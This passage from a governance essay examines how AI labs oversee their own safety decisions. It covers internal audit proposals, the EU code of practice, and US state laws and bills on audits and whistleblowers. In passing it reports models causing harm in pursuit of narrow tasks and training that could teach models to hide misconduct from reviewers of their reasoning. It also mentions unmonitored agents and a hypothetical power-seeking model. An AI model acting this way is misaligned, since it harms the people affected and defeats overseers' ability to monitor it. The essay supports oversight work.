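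The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the first search used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, partly for speed, and missed a set of them. Staff found these in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as before, and found no further incidents as serious as these four.

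The missing transcripts turned up before METR had examined anything. Anthropic's staff went back through their records because an outsider was going to read them, much as the Argentine loan officers became more candid when a successor was due. But the loan officers had been hiding what they knew, whereas Anthropic's staff appear not to have known about the January break-in at all. An outside review can therefore help insiders notice problems as well as report them, provided that they must hand over the original records and not just a summary.

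Anthropic disclosed the incidents before it settled on an explanation for them. It wrote to Congress that they were best understood as a result of the configuration error and were not evidence of misaligned goals, a claim it later walked back. Amodei has since agreed that the company could have handled the letter better. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic (2026) blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

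Anthropic had described both faults in the documents it published with earlier models, but its staff had not prevented the faults from causing harm in tests that ran without the usual safeguards. The staff may have grown used to the faults, or may have judged them tolerable because everyone believed the tests were sealed off.

The company has disclosed other failures that outsiders could hardly have discovered. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes several from the August report. In one, AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. In another, training put pressure on the written reasoning models produce before answering, which could teach them to hide misconduct from anyone who reads it. These disclosures suggest that staff can get bad news into a report that the chief executive and the officer must approve.

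Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review by Claude of its misalignment assessment. A model may well catch errors that tired human readers miss, but of all the reviewers in these cases, Claude comes most directly from what it is reviewing.

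## Laws and proposals for independent oversight inside AI labs

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote most of the rules that govern their own reviewers, and each can change its own. Laws could make such rules harder to change, but current laws mostly require labs to describe their oversight and let them decide who carries it out. Some proposals would go further by changing whom the reviewers answer to.

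### An internal audit team for a lab

A lab's directors rely on its executives for information, and the executives may tell them only what they want to hear. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes an internal audit team that reports directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. The chief risk officer would report to the directors on the size of the risks, and the head of internal audit would advise them on how reliable that report is.

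Suppose a lab has promised to stop training a model if its safeguards are too weak for what the model can do. Stopping would be very expensive, so everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Schuett proposes that auditors attend the meetings, interview staff and read the documents to find out whether anyone has actually checked the safeguards. They would also sit in on discussions of test results, because the people who build a model often test it during training and may play down bad results without realising it.

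The auditors could also take reports from whistleblowers. In Schuett's example, an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Auditors who don't answer to the research lead could take the concern to the board without sending sensitive information outside the company.

In the earlier article on the three lines, Schuett gives final responsibility for first-line risk to the executive in charge of research or products, such as the chief scientific officer or chief technology officer. Both known holders of Anthropic's safety post kept one of those jobs while in the post. Schuett would add a separate chief risk officer reporting to the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

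### Who the auditors would be

Because few people know both AI and auditing, Schuett recommends training some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing. The auditors would probably be new to the lab, while some of the specialists might already work there. A mixed team could therefore include both people who know the lab and outsiders, who tend to read a limit as written.

The proposal puts no limit on which jobs auditors may take next. If a lab used the team to prepare people for jobs in research management, it would recreate the incentive that made internal auditors more lenient in most of the training-ground experiments. Reporting to the board would not fully solve this, especially if the board also controlled those promotions.

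*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* leaves the practical details to later work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses what auditors should vouch for beyond tests of individual models, how much technical information they need, whether they should be employees or contractors, and how often they should audit. Contractors bring some independence but make secrets harder to protect. Research on ordinary internal auditors does not settle which are stricter. One study found outsourced auditors more lenient than in-house ones, and another found the opposite.

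### The drawbacks Schuett concedes

Internal audit slows a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of the methods it used. Fixing them could have delayed the release by weeks or months. Schuett thinks such a delay would be good for society and possibly for the company, but senior researchers may see the auditors as a nuisance.

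Managers can also win auditors over informally, regardless of formal reporting lines. Schuett therefore wants outside auditors and testers as well. Finally, the team's quality would depend on its members, who would have to work without an established method for auditing frontier AI.

There is little evidence of how much internal audit reduces risk. Schuett cites a 2020 survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, in which Carcello and colleagues compared audited and unaudited units of the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. But auditors tend to visit the riskiest units first, where risk has the most room to fall, and the survey recorded managers' impressions rather than measuring risk directly.

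### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models. Companies can meet those duties by following a voluntary code or by other means. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, with the European Commission's enforcement powers due to follow a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

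The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) assigns responsibilities much as the three lines do. It separates overseeing risk, owning it, monitoring it, and giving the board assurance that the whole process works. One accepted way to comply is to give the monitoring to an executive who is not also in charge of research or product development.

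This comes closer than any other current measure to regulating a lab's internal reporting lines. That monitoring role could not go to an executive who runs both research and safety, as Mia Glaese does at OpenAI, or to an Anthropic officer who was also chief science officer. Either company could still give the role to someone else, or show that its own arrangement works equally well.

The code also asks companies to give the staff who manage systemic risk people, money, information and computing power. Those who assess the risk should have "sufficient independence" and suitable incentives. These provisions could help a safety team that is short of computing power, but they let the company decide how much is enough.

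### What American states require

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November and that another state office has opened registration for developers.

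Both laws place their main duties on companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, their "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". That wording is from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and California's is almost identical. A lab could meet this requirement by disclosing that its head of research approves the research division's own models.

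Disclosure still constrains labs somewhat, because New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its own framework and up to $3 million for each later one. A lab that promised an independent reviewer would have to provide one, but it could withdraw the promise if it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause would probably have met that requirement.

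*California SB 53* (2025) protects whistleblowers who are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a breach of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, send them monthly updates on their reports, and brief directors every quarter.

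The protections essentially cover a lab's oversight staff. An engineer who builds models and notices a danger might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead. This gap is significant because some of the strongest objections at Wells Fargo came from managers in the business.

New York's act has no whistleblower section, though it leaves rights under other laws intact. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Californian employees can sue over retaliation themselves, but New York's act gives individuals no right to sue. California's protection helps reviewers who fear dismissal, but it doesn't address the conflict of interest for reviewers who hope to be promoted into research.

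### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone furthest. Its governor signed a similar law on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, and from January 2028 large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with its safety requirements.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the independent audit requirement as the main difference from California's and New York's laws, which have none. California's SB 53 already included the anonymous channel and monthly updates that the law firm presents as improvements on it.

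Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the lab nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and must employ or contract people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor's report must assess the lab's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the requirements.

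That last requirement could help auditors identify a powerless risk officer. At HBOS, for example, an auditor who checked the group risk director's authority would have learned that the director's department had no veto and that the divisions set their own limits. But the Illinois law does not require a lab to give a risk officer a veto, so an auditor could report this weakness without finding a breach.

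The lab also chooses and pays the auditor, who may want next year's contract. A ban on fees that depend on the result does not remove that incentive. The audit clause also does not stop someone from auditing a former team or joining the lab right after the audit. The report must disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest, which might reveal a recent job, but disclosure is weaker than the one-year gap that American law imposes on accounting firms.

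A draft federal bill, the "Great American AI Act", would have the government license and oversee the organisations that audit large labs (DLA Piper, 2026). Auditors would then have a reason to keep the government's trust as well as the client's, provided that the government withdrew licences for lenient work. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme. A New York State Senate bill would let anyone except an affiliate of the developer act as a verifier.

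### Oversight posts at other large developers

In April 2025, Google DeepMind said that a council led by Shane Legg, its co-founder and chief AGI scientist, analysed the risks of very advanced AI and recommended safeguards. A second group, the Responsibility and Safety Council, reviewed projects against the company's AI principles. Its co-chairs were the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and the senior director of responsibility, Helen King.

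Legg, like Anthropic's officer, is a co-founder with a senior scientific post who also leads work on safety. But his council made recommendations, whereas Anthropic's officer approves releases. Ibrahim's job was further from research, but a chief operating officer is still responsible for the company's performance.

Large technology companies such as Microsoft and Google's owner, Alphabet, already have internal audit departments. Schuett found that such departments often neglect AI's risks to society, and suggests assigning some of their auditors to those risks instead of creating a new team. Microsoft's Aether Committee, which advises on AI ethics, and Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about online content, are possible models for a board that does third-line work. Such a board would have to be part of the company but independent of management.

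In 2025, Google and Microsoft signed the EU code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still meet its duties under the AI Act, but it has not accepted the code's provisions on who should monitor risk.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would take some decisions away from labs. Labs would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block dangerous training. A lab with a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

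Under Anthropic's present policy, Amodei and the company's own officer decide whether training is safe enough to continue. A government veto would matter most when both wanted to continue and an evaluator disagreed. The waiting period would help with the shortage of time between launches that David Robinson complained of at OpenAI, but only if the lab let reviewers use those weeks to study the new model.

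David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Large labs can afford compliance more easily than small ones. If evaluators cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, a lab with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 1% of it on them, while a lab with $50 billion would spend 0.01%.

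The strength of this objection depends on which labs a law covers. The main duties in the state laws apply only to labs with more than $500 million in revenue, which exempts most start-ups but not a mid-sized challenger. The waiting period might burden the leading labs more than their followers, since it would apply when a lab had built a much stronger model. Apart from any cost advantage, large labs could also use an evaluator's approval to reassure customers and argue against tougher rules.

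Amodei's plan could improve oversight even if it favours him, so it is more useful to ask who would choose the evaluators, pay them and be able to remove them. The evaluators would be much like the auditors in Illinois if the lab did all three, and closer to bank examiners if a government agency did.

### Which of the four factors each measure changes

| Measure | Origin | Next job | Reporting line | Training |
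| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schuett's internal audit team | Mixes auditors with AI specialists | Unchanged | Moves to the board | Each group learns the other's field |
| EU code | Unchanged | No limit, but asks for suitable incentives | One way to comply separates monitoring from research | Asks for resources, but sets no course of training |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Unchanged | Unchanged | Lab must describe its governance | Unchanged |
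| Illinois audit | Adds an outside firm | Unchanged | Lab chooses and pays the firm | Auditor must show competence |
| Amodei's evaluators | Adds outsiders | Depends on the legislation | Government could overrule the lab | Depends on the legislation |

Neither the EU code nor any of the three state laws restricts where a lab's own reviewers worked before or may work next. Allowing reviewers to come from any previous job is defensible, because labs need people who understand the models and such people are scarce. The lack of limits on their next job is harder to justify, because the evidence for such limits is stronger. A lawmaker could start with a narrow rule barring the lead auditor from joining the lab for a year, like the one the United States already has for senior bank examiners.

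The state laws also don't require the board's approval to dismiss a safety officer, as banking rules do for a chief risk officer. A lab could therefore fire its safety officer for blocking a release. In California the officer might be able to sue afterwards, but the release could go ahead in the meantime.

### Would evaluators inside a lab come to think like its staff?

Evaluators who work in a lab every day will use its tools, learn its vocabulary and see which warnings its staff ignore. If another organisation decides their pay, they should find it easier to raise a problem, but they may still become less likely to notice one as they absorb their colleagues' assumptions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits its resident inspectors' time at each plant, but has had few ways to measure whether they stay objective.

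OpenAI's pilot with outside assessors and METR's closer access to Anthropic both date from autumn 2026, so they are too new to settle the question. A fair test would compare the same evaluators' judgements after a few months and after several years, ideally on similar evidence.

Evaluators may share some of the staff's assumptions before they arrive, because both groups often move in the social circles that Holden Karnofsky warned about. Rotating evaluators between labs would expose habits specific to one company, since an evaluator who had just come from OpenAI might be surprised by what Anthropic treated as routine. Rotation would do little about beliefs shared across a whole field, like the relaxed attitude to O-rings that Robert Ebeling met throughout the solid-rocket industry.

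Evaluators could guard against this by writing down, before they start, what evidence would make them object. Colleagues who had never worked in the lab could then use its raw records to check a sample of the evaluators' decisions against that original standard.

Evaluators may also want to work for the lab, which needs people with their skills. Tino Cuéllar's move from the Long-Term Benefit Trust to a job at Anthropic shows that an overseer can become an employee. OpenAI's pilot has protocols on cooling-off periods, so OpenAI at least recognises the problem. If the law comes to require evaluators, the labs that hope to hire them should not decide how long those periods last.
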